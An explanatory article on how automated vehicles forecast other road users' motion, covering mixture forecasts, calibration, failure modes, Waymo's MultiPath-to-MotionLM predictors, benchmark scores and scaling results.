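# How automated vehicles forecast what other drivers will do, and what happens when the forecast is wrong

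## What a motion predictor forecasts and how a planner uses it

Motion prediction is the part of automated driving that forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle needs these forecasts because it has to act before it can know what the drivers around it will do. At 50 km/h it travels about 14 metres every second, and in that second the car in the next lane may turn, yield, merge or stop. The vehicle's sensors cannot detect the other driver's *intention*, meaning the manoeuvre the driver plans to carry out, so the vehicle has to infer it. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) points out that the movement observed so far may not be enough to determine that intention.

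A useful forecast contains several possible futures, each with a probability, and the vehicle chooses its manoeuvre based on them. When the forecast is wrong, the vehicle may drive into a gap that is about to close, or brake hard for a car that was going to stay where it was. The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives the vehicle. The *ego vehicle* is the automated vehicle under discussion, as distinct from the traffic around it.

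### From sensors to a manoeuvre

Many automated driving systems divide the work among modules that run one after another. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) describe the usual chain in *Closing the Loop*. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and headings. The motion predictor uses that list to forecast how each object will move. The planner then chooses the automated vehicle's path and speed, and a controller turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats continuously while the vehicle drives. Some newer systems replace the chain with one large network that computes a path directly from sensor data, but the modular design remains popular because engineers can inspect and validate each module separately.

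The predictor takes in the recent tracks of the target vehicle and its neighbours, the road layout and lane markings, and the traffic lights and speed limits in force. In the experiments of Bouzidi and colleagues, a predictor receives one second of past movement, sampled ten times a second, and the map within 100 metres of the target, and forecasts the next six seconds. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) describes the output as a fixed number K of candidate paths for each target, each with a confidence score. Each path is a list of future positions at regular time steps.

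Both the forecast and the plan depend on accurate perception. If the tracker swaps the identities of two cars, the predictor extrapolates from a history that neither car has. Most benchmarks leave out such errors and supply clean, curated tracks, as Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) discuss at length in their survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*.

The planner solves an optimisation problem over a short horizon. It searches for the steering and acceleration commands with the lowest total penalty for things such as slow progress, jerky motion and deviation from the route. The commands must be physically possible for the vehicle, obey the traffic rules and avoid collisions. To avoid collisions, the planner uses the forecasts to keep clear of where other vehicles are expected to be.

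Planners differ in how much of the forecast they use. A single-trajectory planner uses only the most probable path of each road user and relies on replanning a moment later if the other car does something else. It therefore gains nothing from accurate probabilities for the other paths. A contingency planner makes a plan that starts the same way for every possible future, then has a separate continuation for each.

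### Three kinds of uncertainty

When a predictor cannot determine whether a car approaching a junction will turn right or go straight on, the uncertainty is about intention. Even if the driver does turn right, the car may swing wide or cut close to the kerb, and it may slow down early or late. Wang and colleagues call this motion uncertainty. They class both kinds as *aleatoric*, meaning that they would remain even for a perfectly trained model, because the same situation can lead to different outcomes.

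They distinguish both from *epistemic* uncertainty, which concerns the model itself. Their example is a construction site with a layout that never appeared in the training data. The predictor will still produce paths and scores there, but they may be unreliable. More and better data reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they can't reveal what a driver will do before the driver has decided. One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models and compare their forecasts. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data didn't cover that kind of scene.

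A planner that is unsure what another driver intends benefits from delaying its commitment to a maneuver, because the doubt tends to clear up within a second or two as the other car either starts to turn or doesn't. Waiting helps much less when the predictor has no adequate model of what is in front of the vehicle.

### The forecast as a mixture

The standard way to write down a forecast with several futures is as a mixture of distributions:

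p(path | scene) = Σ P(mode) × p(path | mode)

The left side is the probability density of a particular future path, given the scene. A *mode* is one distinct possible future, such as "turns right". P(mode) is the probability of that future, and these probabilities add up to 1. The term p(path | mode) describes how the path may vary within a mode, and Σ means the products are summed over all modes. Both terms on the right also depend on the scene, but the notation omits this.

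P(mode) represents intention uncertainty, and p(path | mode) represents motion uncertainty. The latter is usually a Gaussian, or bell curve, around an expected position at each time step, with a covariance that gives its width in each direction. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) passes a forecast of this form from a learned predictor to a planner. Each mode has a probability and, for every step, an expected position, heading and speed. The formula has no term for epistemic uncertainty, so it produces precise-looking numbers in unfamiliar scenes as readily as in familiar ones.

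A forecast with several modes is a *multimodal forecast*. (In work on language models, the word refers to combining text with images.) Several modes are useful because a single forecast path can end where no car would drive. Suppose the car at the junction is equally likely to go straight or turn right. In three seconds it will be either 30 metres ahead of its present position, or 14 metres ahead and 10 metres to the right. The average of the two is a point 22 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right, which at many junctions is the pavement on the far corner. A model that must output one path, and that learns by minimising squared distance to what cars really did, will forecast that point, because the average minimises squared distance. Wang and colleagues describe this as typical of single-path models, whose forecasts land "halfway between a right turn and going straight".

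Widening the single bell curve makes it cover both real destinations, but it assigns them low probability and still peaks where no car will be. A planner using this forecast avoids an empty corner and may treat the lane as clearer than it is.

### When a small probability should make a car brake

A simple example with two actions, braking and carrying on, shows how a planner uses the probabilities. The ego vehicle is driving along a motorway, and a car in the next lane may cut in just ahead of it. Braking carries a penalty of 1, for lost time and discomfort, and a collision carries a penalty of 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that braking always prevents the collision and that carrying on always leads to one if the other car cuts in.

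If the probability of a cut-in is p, carrying on has an expected penalty of 50 × p, and braking has a penalty of 1 whether or not the other car cuts in. The two are equal when p is 1/50, or 2%. Above 2% the planner should brake, even when the other car will almost certainly stay in its lane.

Suppose the predictor gives the cut-in a probability of 1% when the true probability is 10%. The planner carries on because it calculates an expected cost of 0.5, less than the cost of 1 for braking, but the real expected cost is 5. Over 1,000 such encounters, the vehicle has 100 collisions at a total cost of 5,000, whereas braking every time would have cost 1,000.

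A forecast error does harm here when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the braking threshold, so the size of the error is a poor guide to the harm. A forecast of 10% where the truth is 40% is off by 30 percentage points but does no harm, since the planner brakes either way. A forecast of 10% where the truth is 1% is off by only 9 points, but it causes needless braking, which wastes an average of 0.5 units per encounter. With the values used here, an error that wrongly leads the planner not to brake does more harm than one that causes needless braking.

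*Calibration* is how closely a predictor's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated predictor gives a cut-in a probability of 1% on 1,000 occasions, about 10 of those cars cut in. In the example above, about 100 do, so the forecast is *overconfident*, meaning that it puts too much probability on one future, in this case the car staying in its lane.

A real collision is far worse than fifty unpleasant brakings. If it is treated as 5,000 times as bad as one, the threshold for braking drops to 0.02%. Calibration matters most at low probabilities, but it is also hardest to measure there, because it takes about 50,000 forecasts of 0.02% to see about 10 events.

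Calibration is not sufficient either, because forecasts also have to separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones. A predictor that gave every neighbouring car the same average cut-in rate would be perfectly calibrated over the whole population but useless for deciding which car to brake for.

Wang and colleagues found few studies that test calibration, which is whether a predictor's stated likelihoods match real outcomes. In their assessment, current systems often overstate uncertainty in familiar situations and understate it in novel or interactive ones, when the reverse would be safer. The most common benchmark score, minADE, is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the K forecast paths, so the probabilities do not affect it. Two predictors that draw the same accurate cut-in path get the same minADE, even if one gives it 1% and the other 10%. Bouzidi and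 colleagues criticise the benchmarks for this.

### Four ways a forecast can be wrong

The mixture formula helps to sort the possible errors, because each of them sits in a different place.

A forecast may not include the true future, a problem called a *missing mode*. Suppose the predictor offers three modes for the neighbouring car, "keeps its speed", "slows down" and "speeds up", all in the car's own lane. The cut-in then has a probability of zero, so the planner will not brake for it, however large the collision cost. A mode can be missing because the training data held nothing similar, or because of mode collapse, where a model's candidate paths all cluster around the same future. Adding modes freely does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that implausible futures can overwhelm the planner, and Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*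 that too many unlikely ones can cause abrupt braking in ordinary traffic.

A forecast may contain the right modes but have *wrong mode probabilities*, as in the cut-in example. Wu and colleagues traced one cause to a common training method for neural predictors, which adjusts only the candidate path closest to each recorded path. This keeps the candidates diverse but splits one intention over many of them. Suppose a right turn has a true probability of 60%, divided over 30 candidates at 2% each, while going straight has 40%, divided over five candidates at 8% each. Planners rarely have time to evaluate dozens of paths, so the system keeps only the five most probable of perhaps 64. All five go straight, so the error in the probabilities has removed the right turn from the forecast, even though it is the more likely manoeuvre.

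To test how much this matters, Wu and colleagues kept all 64 paths fixed and retrained only the probabilities, sharing the credit for each recorded path among neighbouring candidates. On the nuScenes driving dataset, with a predictor called Wayformer, the average error in the final position of the best of five selected paths fell from 8.3 metres to 5.7. The whole gain came from better probabilities, since the paths had not changed. On Waymo's larger dataset, the same step reduced the error only from 11.0 metres to 10.4, and the share of scenes in which all five paths missed rose from about 70% to 76%. The diagnosis looks sound to that extent, but the remedy is partial. These were also open-loop tests, which compare forecasts with recorded driving without a vehicle acting on them, so they don't show how a vehicle would have behaved.

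*Wrong spread* is an error in p(path | mode). The predictor may give the right manoeuvre the right probability but underestimate how far the car could stray from the expected path. Suppose the ego vehicle will pass another car with one metre to spare, and the other car's sideways position follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the chance that the other car drifts a full metre towards the ego vehicle is about 0.04%. With the same expected path but a standard deviation of 1 metre, the chance is 16%, which calls for a different action.

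Predictors can learn the spread from data. *DD-MDN* (2026), a paper on forecasting how people move, explains the usual training objective, the negative log-likelihood. For a single bell curve, one term grows as the true position gets more standard deviations away from the expected one, and another grows with the spread. The first term becomes large if the curve is too narrow and the second if it is too wide, so training pushes the width towards the typical size of the errors. The resulting width suits data that resembles the training data. Some predictors use one fixed width instead.

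Finally, the forecast may neglect or misjudge *the ego vehicle's own influence*. The formula conditions on the current scene, but the other driver will respond to what the ego vehicle does next. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, the chance of a cut-in may be 10%. If it slows down and opens a gap, the chance may rise to 30%. No single number is correct, because the probability depends on the plan the planner has yet to choose. The solution is to forecast p(path | scene, ego plan), running the predictor once for every candidate plan. Wang and colleagues call this ego-conditioned prediction. It takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates.

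Conditioning the forecast on the ego vehicle's plan also carries a risk. During training, the "plan" is whatever the recording vehicle did. Other drivers may have slowed when that vehicle moved forward, but perhaps because of a red light that stopped everyone. A model that treats this as a response to the ego vehicle will overestimate how readily others yield to it, and a planner that relies on the model will push into gaps, expecting other drivers to make room when they may not.

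### From filter banks to learned predictors

Motion prediction for vehicles predates the current wave of neural networks. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) sorted existing methods into three classes. Physics-based models extrapolate a car's motion from its speed and heading. Manoeuvre-based models first identify the manoeuvre the driver is making, then forecast a path that fits it. Interaction-aware models, which were still few in 2014, also account for how vehicles affect one another.

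Early methods relied mainly on the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of a car's position and speed. It predicts the next step under a fixed assumption about the motion, then corrects the prediction with the next measurement. Each filter can represent only one kind of motion, so to cover several, engineers run multiple filters in parallel and compare how well their predictions fit the measurements. *Behavior Identification and Prediction for a Probabilistic Risk Framework* (2019) uses three filters. One assumes straight driving at constant speed, and the other two assume the smooth sideways curve of a lane change to the left or to the right. As the car starts to drift left, the left-change filter predicts its position better than the others, and that filter's probability rises. These probabilities serve as P(mode) in the mixture.

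Variations on this scheme were common. *How would surround vehicles move?* (2018) combined a manoeuvre classifier with filters for constant velocity, constant acceleration and constant turn rate. *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Modal Obstacle Uncertainty Predictions* (2022) used seven manoeuvres instead of the usual three, and treated uncertainty about the manoeuvre separately from uncertainty about the path. All these methods require someone to list the manoeuvres in advance, and any manoeuvre left off the list becomes a missing mode. A short list may be enough for motorway traffic, but it is hard to decide where the list should end for a crowded roundabout. Learned predictors, which take their patterns from large collections of recorded driving, now dominate the benchmarks.

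Older filter-based methods are still used alongside neural networks, and sometimes within them. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026) feeds the output of a bank of filters into a neural network. On the nuScenes dataset, the filter bank assigned average probabilities of 54% to constant velocity, 28% to speeding up or slowing down, and 18% to turning. Most of the recorded driving was routine, so a predictor trained on such data has few examples of rare manoeuvres to learn from.

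Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, show how far the classical approach can go on a narrow task. Their model estimates whether a car on a motorway will keep its lane, change left or change right within the next few seconds. It is a recursive Bayesian filter, which means that it updates its probabilities at every video frame:

new P(intention) ∝ P(observation | intention) × Σ P(intention | previous intention) × previous P(previous intention)

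The sum adjusts the previous estimate for the chance that the driver has changed plans since the last frame. The factor in front weights each intention by how well it explains the latest observation. The ∝ sign means the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the carried-forward estimate is 90% for keeping the lane, 8% for left and 2% for right, and the car drifts slightly to the left. Let the likelihood of such a drift be 0.6 if the driver intends to go left, 0.1 if the driver intends to keep the lane and 0.05 if the driver intends to go right. After one update, the probability of a left change is about 35%. After a second such observation, it is about 76%, assuming the driver's plans have not changed in between. The calculation treats the two observations as independent, but at 25 frames a second they are nearly the same evidence counted twice, which can make a filter overconfident.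 Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption holds only approximately.

They tested the filter on highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways. Their best version, which uses an ensemble of decision trees to weigh the observations, classified 99.5% of cases correctly one second ahead and 89.2% six seconds ahead. A neural network from an earlier study had reached 83.9% at six seconds, probably on a different sample of the same data. The car's own speed and acceleration, including any sideways movement, contributed more to the predictions than the positions of its neighbours, so many of the lane changes the filter detects have probably already begun to show. The recordings all come from sunny days and from an overhead camera that captures every car, though the filter still performed well when the researchers deleted most of the data on neighbouring vehicles.

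They also measured calibration, which is unusual in this field. They sorted the forecasts into ten bins, 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compared the average forecast in each bin with the share of cars that did change lanes. The average gap was 5.6 percentage points. A correction fitted on separate data reduced it to 2.2 points without loss of accuracy. That is a good result by the usual standard, but the remaining average gap is still larger than the 2% threshold in the cut-in example. The bins are also too coarse for that decision, because forecasts of 1% and 10% fall into the same one.

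The test set also contained far more lane changes than real traffic does. Its roughly 480 cases were split equally among left changes, right changes and cars that kept their lane, so two in three cars changed lanes. On a real motorway, the share at any given moment is far smaller. If it is one in fifty, a forecast of 50% that matches the frequencies in the balanced sample corresponds to a real probability of about 1%. This is because the evidence behind the forecast halves the odds of a lane change, from 2:1 to 1:1 in the sample and from 1:49 to 1:98 on the road. A planner that treated the 50% as the real probability would brake for that car, although under the penalties assumed above it should have carried on.

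## Waymo's predictors from MultiPath onwards: how learned models represent intention

In the filter-based methods, the modes in the mixture formula came from a list of manoeuvres that engineers wrote. A learned predictor has to learn its modes from recorded driving, and it isn't obvious what form they should take. Since 2019 Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has published a series of predictors whose modes have taken different forms. The first used a fixed set of template paths, and the more recent ones don't use templates.

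### Fixed template paths

For *MultiPath*, Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019) took the recorded paths of road users and shifted and rotated them so that all began at the same point and in the same direction. They then grouped the paths with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into K groups, each around its own average. These averages became the model's *anchors*. One anchor may look like a lane change and another like a car slowing down, but nobody labelled them, and the model uses the same anchors for every scene.

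For each anchor, the network computes a probability and, at every future time step, an offset and a spread. The offsets bend the template to fit the road, so that a generic right turn follows the kerb of a particular junction. The forecast is the mixture from the previous section with its parts filled in:

p(path | scene) = Σ P(anchor | scene) × Π N(position; anchor position + offset, covariance)

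N is a bell curve, and Π means multiplying over the time steps. The first factor represents what Chai and colleagues call "intent uncertainty", and the second what they call "control uncertainty". Multiplying the time steps treats them as independent for a given anchor, which lets the network compute the whole path in one pass. However, the formula describes only where the car may be at each moment, not how a deviation carries over to the next. For example, it doesn't capture that a car half a metre left of its expected path after two seconds will almost certainly still be left of it a fifth of a second later.

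To test what the anchors contribute, researchers simulated a three-way junction where 30% of cars went left, 50% took the middle road and 20% went right. With three anchors, MultiPath recovered these probabilities. A model that could output only one path predicted the average of the three roads. A model with five paths and no anchors ended up using only one or two of those paths, whatever the learning rate.

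On about 200 hours of real driving from North American cities, MultiPath's most probable path was off by an average of 1.17 metres over six seconds, the same as the path of a comparable single-path model. The best of its five most probable paths was off by only 0.58 metres. The anchors helped the model include a path close to the true one among its predictions, but didn't help it pick the most likely path, so they are useful only if the planner uses more than the top prediction.

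### Correcting only the nearest mode

Training uses recorded scenes with known outcomes. The network takes in the scene and outputs K paths with their probabilities. The training program then measures how far each path lies from the one the car really took and picks the closest, here written k*. (MultiPath measures from the anchors, its successors from the network's own paths.) Finally, the program adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

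loss = −log P(k* | scene) − log p(true path | k*, scene)

The first term trains a classifier to forecast which mode will be nearest to what happens. Reducing it raises the probability of k* and lowers the others, since the probabilities add up to 1. The second term corrects path k*, and falls when the path moves towards what happened or when its spread better fits the remaining error. The other paths do not appear in this term, so it doesn't move them.

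At the junction from the previous section, a car ends up either 30 metres ahead, or 14 metres ahead and 10 to the right. Early in training, path A of a two-mode predictor ends 25 metres ahead and 2 to the right, and path B ends 18 ahead and 7 to the right. In the first recording, the car goes straight on. Its end point is 5.4 metres from A's and 13.9 from B's, so training moves A towards it and leaves B unchanged. In the second recording, the car turns right. Its end point is 5 metres from B's and 13.6 from A's, so only B moves. After many recordings, A ends at the first destination and B at the second. If every recording had corrected both paths, both would have settled on the average of the two destinations.

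The method works only if each predicted path is sometimes the closest to the recorded one. A path that starts far from all recorded driving is never the closest, so training never corrects it and the predictor loses a mode. Chai and colleagues saw this collapse in their synthetic test. Fixed anchors prevent it because each anchor has its own share of the recordings from the start.

### What the classifier's probabilities mean

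The classifier learns how often each mode is the nearest one, which need not match how often drivers make any particular manoeuvre. Suppose that at the same junction 60% of cars go straight on at normal speed, 30% turn right, and 10% go straight on but brake, ending only 16 metres ahead in their own lane. A braking car's end point is 14 metres from the end of path A but about 10 metres from the end of path B, so the car counts as a B. The classifier therefore learns to give B a probability of 40%, although only 30% of cars turn.

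Path B also shifts because it must now cover both groups. Its best end point becomes 14.5 metres ahead and 7.5 metres to the right, between the turning cars and the braking ones. Nearest-mode training therefore prevents averaging across modes, but each mode still averages the cars assigned to it. An ego vehicle following this car would get no warning of a stop in its own lane, because the braking cars' 10% is included in a mode that looks like a turn. More modes would give the braking car its own path but might split one intention over many candidates, the fault that Wu and colleagues traced.

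Training data also affects the probabilities. Most vehicles in the MultiPath recordings were parked or driving straight at constant speed. To teach the network more interesting behaviour, Chai and colleagues sorted the recorded paths by curvature and length and limited each type to 5% of the dataset. The classifier will therefore tend to overestimate the probability of turns and other uncommon paths, as with the balanced motorway sample of Kılınç and colleagues. This error leads to needless braking more often than to a missed manoeuvre.

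### Learned anchors and intended end points

In any given scene, most fixed anchors are irrelevant. A template for a sharp left turn is useless on a motorway, yet the network still has to assign it a probability near zero. *MultiPath++* (Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets the network learn its anchors. Each is a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the network's other parameters, and that the network combines with information about the scene to produce a path. The same anchor may produce a left turn at one junction and a slow approach at another, so it no longer has a fixed shape.

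In a direct comparison on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded driving, learned anchors reduced the final-position error of the best of six paths from 2.99 metres to 2.31. The share of cases in which all six paths ended more than two metres off after eight seconds fell from 58% to 44%. The result contradicts the earlier finding that models without fixed anchors collapse. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that richer inputs and larger training batches explain the discrepancy, but they did not test this separately. One of those inputs is the road, which MultiPath received as a top-down picture and MultiPath++ receives as short line segments.

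MultiPath++ produces 320 candidate paths, 64 from each of five output networks. That is far more than a planner can use, so a merging step reduces them to six. It first picks the path with the most probability in its neighbourhood, then the one that adds most to what the first already covers, and so on. Each chosen path gets the combined probability of the candidates it represents. This can recombine an intention split across many candidates. For example, thirty right-turn candidates at 2% each add up to 60% if they lie close enough together. But the choice of six also depends partly on the score the developers want to improve, and this rule favours the variety that the benchmark rewards. When a network with 64 merged candidates replaced one with exactly six, a score that rewards hits on diverse manoeuvres rose from 0.24 to 0.37, while the average error of the best path grew from 0.98 metres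 to 1.06.

*Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) kept the mixture and the nearest-mode loss and rebuilt the rest around *attention*, an operation in which each element of a network's input collects information from the other elements, with weights that the network computes from their content. The model has one learned starting vector, or *query*, per mode. Each query collects information relevant to its future from the encoded scene, such as a neighbour's track or the state of a traffic light, and the network turns the result into a path, a spread and a probability. A Wayformer query represents intention in much the same way as a MultiPath++ anchor. The main advance was a simpler encoder that treats tracks, lanes and lights alike. The paper also reports, without giving figures, that Wayformer models "showed good understanding of the scene" in simulation and on real vehicles.

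Motion Transformer (MTR), a non-Waymo model that Shaoshuai Shi and colleagues presented in 2022, uses queries that a person can interpret. Each query belongs to an *intention point*, a place where the road user may be at the end of the forecast. MTR finds these points by running k-means clustering on the end points of recorded paths, as *ControlMTR* (2024) explains. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports that they lead to considerably better forecasts than an evenly spaced 8 × 8 grid. MTR and Wayformer rank in a different order when a planner acts on their forecasts than they do on benchmarks, as the section on simulation discusses.

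Like MultiPath's anchors, MTR's intention points are the same in every scene, so many of them fall off the road. *ControlMTR* replaces them with points along the lanes that the target may legally follow from its present position. This wastes fewer queries, but it leaves no intention point for a driver who makes an illegal turn. Unless the network adjusts a neighbouring path far enough, the forecast will have no mode for that turn, which is a safety risk because the ego vehicle especially needs to predict illegal manoeuvres.

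Li and colleagues still cluster recorded paths with k-means, then build one forecast per group as a weighted average of recorded paths that match what the target has done so far. They let a path belong partly to several groups, which softens the boundary that put the braking car in the wrong mode. The forecasts stay within the range of the recorded paths, which keeps them plausible but means the method can't predict a manoeuvre missing from the recordings.

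### Motion as a sequence of tokens

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) drops anchors and queries and uses the method of language models instead. A language model splits text into *tokens*, roughly words or parts of words, and learns the probability of each possible next token. In MotionLM, a token stands for a car's movement over half a second, so an eight-second path takes 16 tokens. The vocabulary has 13 values for each of two directions, giving 169 tokens. The zero token means "move as in the last step", so a car at constant speed produces a run of zeros.

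Training raises the probability of the token that matches what the car did next. It does not need to identify a nearest mode, because the probabilities across the 169 tokens can have several peaks without averaging them. At the point where a driver would begin to turn, "curve right" may get 30% and "carry on" 60%. To produce a path, the system draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats. The model has no single unit for "turns right", which corresponds to many different token sequences that all bend right.

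Planners and benchmarks still need a short list of predictions, so Seff and colleagues draw up to 512 sample paths from each of up to eight separately trained copies of the model and group them into six modes. The braking car would have its own sequences among the samples. The probability of a mode is the share of samples that fall into it. This is closer to the probability of a manoeuvre than a nearest-mode classifier's output, because modes no longer compete to be nearest during training.

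Sampling estimates low probabilities poorly. In 512 samples, a cut-in that the model considers 1% likely appears about five times on average, but by chance it may appear twice or eight times. A cut-in at the previous section's stricter braking threshold of 0.02% would appear in only about one in ten sets of 512 samples. Chai and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 as a reason to compute probabilities directly. Errors can also build up, because the model learns to predict each new token from the car's true movements but in use predicts it from its own earlier guesses. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that it did not prevent good results.

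### Two cars at a crossing

Most of these models forecast each road user separately. Suppose a northbound and an eastbound car reach an unmarked crossing together, one driver always lets the other through, and each car goes first half the time. A *per-vehicle* (or marginal) forecast gives each car a 50% chance of going, which is perfectly calibrated. But multiplying the two forecasts gives a 25% chance that both cars go and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait, even though neither ever happens.

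A *joint* forecast assigns probabilities to combinations: 50% for "northbound goes, eastbound waits", 50% for the reverse, and zero for both going or both waiting. The per-vehicle forecast is sufficient if the ego vehicle has to avoid only the northbound car. But if it plans to cross while both cars wait, multiplying the per-vehicle forecasts gives a 25% chance of an opening when the true chance is zero.

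Listing every combination of paths soon becomes impractical, since six paths for each of eight road users make about 1.7 million. Seff and colleagues instead sample the cars' motion together in half-second steps. Each car's next token depends on what both cars have done so far, so if the northbound car accelerates in one step, the eastbound car is more likely to brake in the next. The cars don't react to each other within a step, which is realistic because a driver typically needs at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. The same procedure can hold the ego vehicle to a candidate plan while it samples the others.

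The researchers compared this model with a version in which the road users ignored each other after the start. The forecast paths of two interacting road users overlapped in 4.0% of cases in the independent version and 2.9% in the joint version. Real road users seldom collide, so most of the remaining overlaps are presumably errors too. MTR produced its joint forecasts in the benchmark by multiplying its per-vehicle probabilities, the shortcut that fails at the crossing.

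### A diffusion predictor

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, are another way to sample possible futures. *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling* (Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues, 2026) applies one to German motorway traffic. In training, the network learns to remove random noise added to a car's recorded accelerations and turning rates. To forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a five-second sequence of accelerations and turning rates remains. A simple vehicle model converts this sequence into a path, so every forecast is one that a car could drive.

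Different noise produces a different path. The system draws several paths, then fits a mixture of bell curves to them to recover modes and their probabilities. An earlier version produced only one path because each took so long to compute, but the new one needs as little as a hundredth of the time. In the researchers' illustration, nine samples fall into two groups. Nine is a small number for estimating probabilities, because that many samples will miss a manoeuvre with a true probability of 10% about 39% of the time.

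Unusually, a separate network assigns the last three seconds of traffic to one of a fixed number of scenario categories, and the diffusion network receives only the category's number. Two scenes in the same category therefore get much the same spread of manoeuvres, even if a gap in one makes a lane change far more likely. Neumeier and colleagues also measure how far a scene lies from the typical members of its category and weaken the category's influence on the forecast when the distance is large. This distance gives the predictor a rough signal of epistemic uncertainty, which a plain mixture lacks.

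### What the benchmark scores reward

The usual test for these models is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It contains about 103,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, cut into 1.1 million examples with one second of history and eight seconds to forecast. A predictor outputs six paths per road user, each with a probability. In the interactive version, it outputs six joint futures for two road users.

For paths of T time steps, the minADE score from the previous section is:

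minADE = min over k of (1/T) × Σ |forecast position of path k − true position|

The *miss rate* is the share of road users for whom none of the six paths comes within certain limits of the true position at a given time. There are separate limits along and across the direction of travel, and both grow with the road user's speed and with how far ahead the forecast looks.

Suppose two models predict the same six paths for a car that turns right. One path follows the turn with an average error of 0.5 metres, and the other five are 10 metres off. The first model gives the correct path a probability of 1%, and the second gives it 60%. Two further scores distinguish the models, and lower is better for both. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses wADE, which averages the errors of all paths weighted by their probabilities. The other score is the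 negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct path.

| Score | True path at 1% | True path at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| minADE | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Counts as a miss | no | no |
| wADE | 9.9 m | 4.3 m |
| −log probability | 4.6 | 0.5 |

Although wADE separates the two models, it rewards overconfidence. If a car goes straight on nine times in ten and turns right once in ten, with the two paths 10 metres apart on average, the correct forecast of 90% and 10% has an expected wADE of 1.8 metres. A forecast of 100% straight on scores better, at 1.0 metres. The logarithmic score doesn't reward overconfidence, because it averages 0.33 for the correct forecast and becomes infinite for the other as soon as one car turns.

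The benchmark's main ranking score, mean average precision (mAP), also uses the probabilities, but only their order. For each type of manoeuvre, it sorts the forecasts by probability and measures how many of the most confident ones were right. Halving every probability would leave the score unchanged. A predictor can therefore lead the ranking even if its probabilities are badly calibrated for deciding when to brake.

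In November 2021, MultiPath++ ranked first for per-vehicle forecasts, with a minADE of 0.556 metres and a miss rate of 13.4%. When Seff and colleagues published MotionLM in September 2023, it led the interactive ranking with an mAP of 0.218, against 0.204 for MTR. For per-vehicle forecasts it ranked second, behind a variant of MTR, with a minADE of 0.551 metres and a miss rate of 10.6%. Over those two years, the best of the six predicted paths hardly became more accurate on average, but all six missed in fewer cases.

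### What more data and computing power change

Baniodeh and colleagues, also at Waymo, tested how much a MotionLM-type predictor improves when it is made larger. They trained 84 models with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model jointly forecast the motion of eight road users over 11 seconds. The training loss fell steadily and predictably as computing power increased, and minADE and wADE fell with it.

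For the same computing budget, the best forecasting model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. The researchers suspect this is because ordinary driving contains so few examples of uncommon manoeuvres. If they are right, more recordings would help more with missing modes than a larger network would. Small models can also run in a car, and drawing more samples from one can match the performance of a larger model. Beyond a certain point, though, the larger model uses computing power more efficiently.

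The loss curve flattened at the high end, and Baniodeh and colleagues leave the cause open. The models may have been approaching the aleatoric limit, which is set by the part of other drivers' behaviour that no model can forecast from the scene. The flattening could also come from the limited dataset or from details that the perception system doesn't pass on, such as a driver's gestures.

They also briefly retrained the models to output a plan for the ego vehicle alone, given a route, and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Larger models failed in fewer scenarios, where a failure was either a collision or a run in which the vehicle made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Larger models therefore drove more like people, but it is unclear from this count how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

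### Plans without forecasts

After that retraining, the model no longer outputs forecasts for other road users, and what it learned about other drivers remains only in its internal calculations. It still takes a list of tracked objects as input, whereas a fully *end-to-end* model produces a plan directly from camera images.

*MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) presents a small model of this kind, based on MTR. The model takes in three forward-facing camera images, four seconds of the ego vehicle's own motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). It outputs 20 candidate plans for the next five seconds, each with a probability. Training corrects only the plan closest to what the human driver did and raises its probability. The probabilities therefore estimate how likely a human driver was to choose each plan, not what nearby cars will do or how risky each plan is.

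An engineer can still examine the candidate plans. If one of them involves braking, its probability shows how close it came to being chosen. The engineer can also change the inputs. When Keskar and colleagues replaced the camera images with blank ones, the average error of the plans barely changed. The model was evidently extrapolating the ego vehicle's own motion and making little use of the traffic in front of it. The average error alone would not have revealed this, even though the test recordings featured rare and difficult situations. This was one small research model, but the blank-image test works on any model of this type.

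A third possibility is to search the network's internal activity for quantities that it doesn't output. *Words in Motion* (2024) looks for interpretable features of motion in the hidden states of Wayformer and two other predictors. Those models output forecasts for other road users, so researchers can compare what they find in the hidden states with the forecasts. They can't make that comparison with a model that outputs only a plan for its own vehicle. If a vehicle using such a model keeps going when another car cuts in, its log contains no probability for the cut-in, so an investigator can't tell from the log whether the model failed to detect the other car, predicted that it would stay in its lane, or predicted the cut-in and continued anyway.

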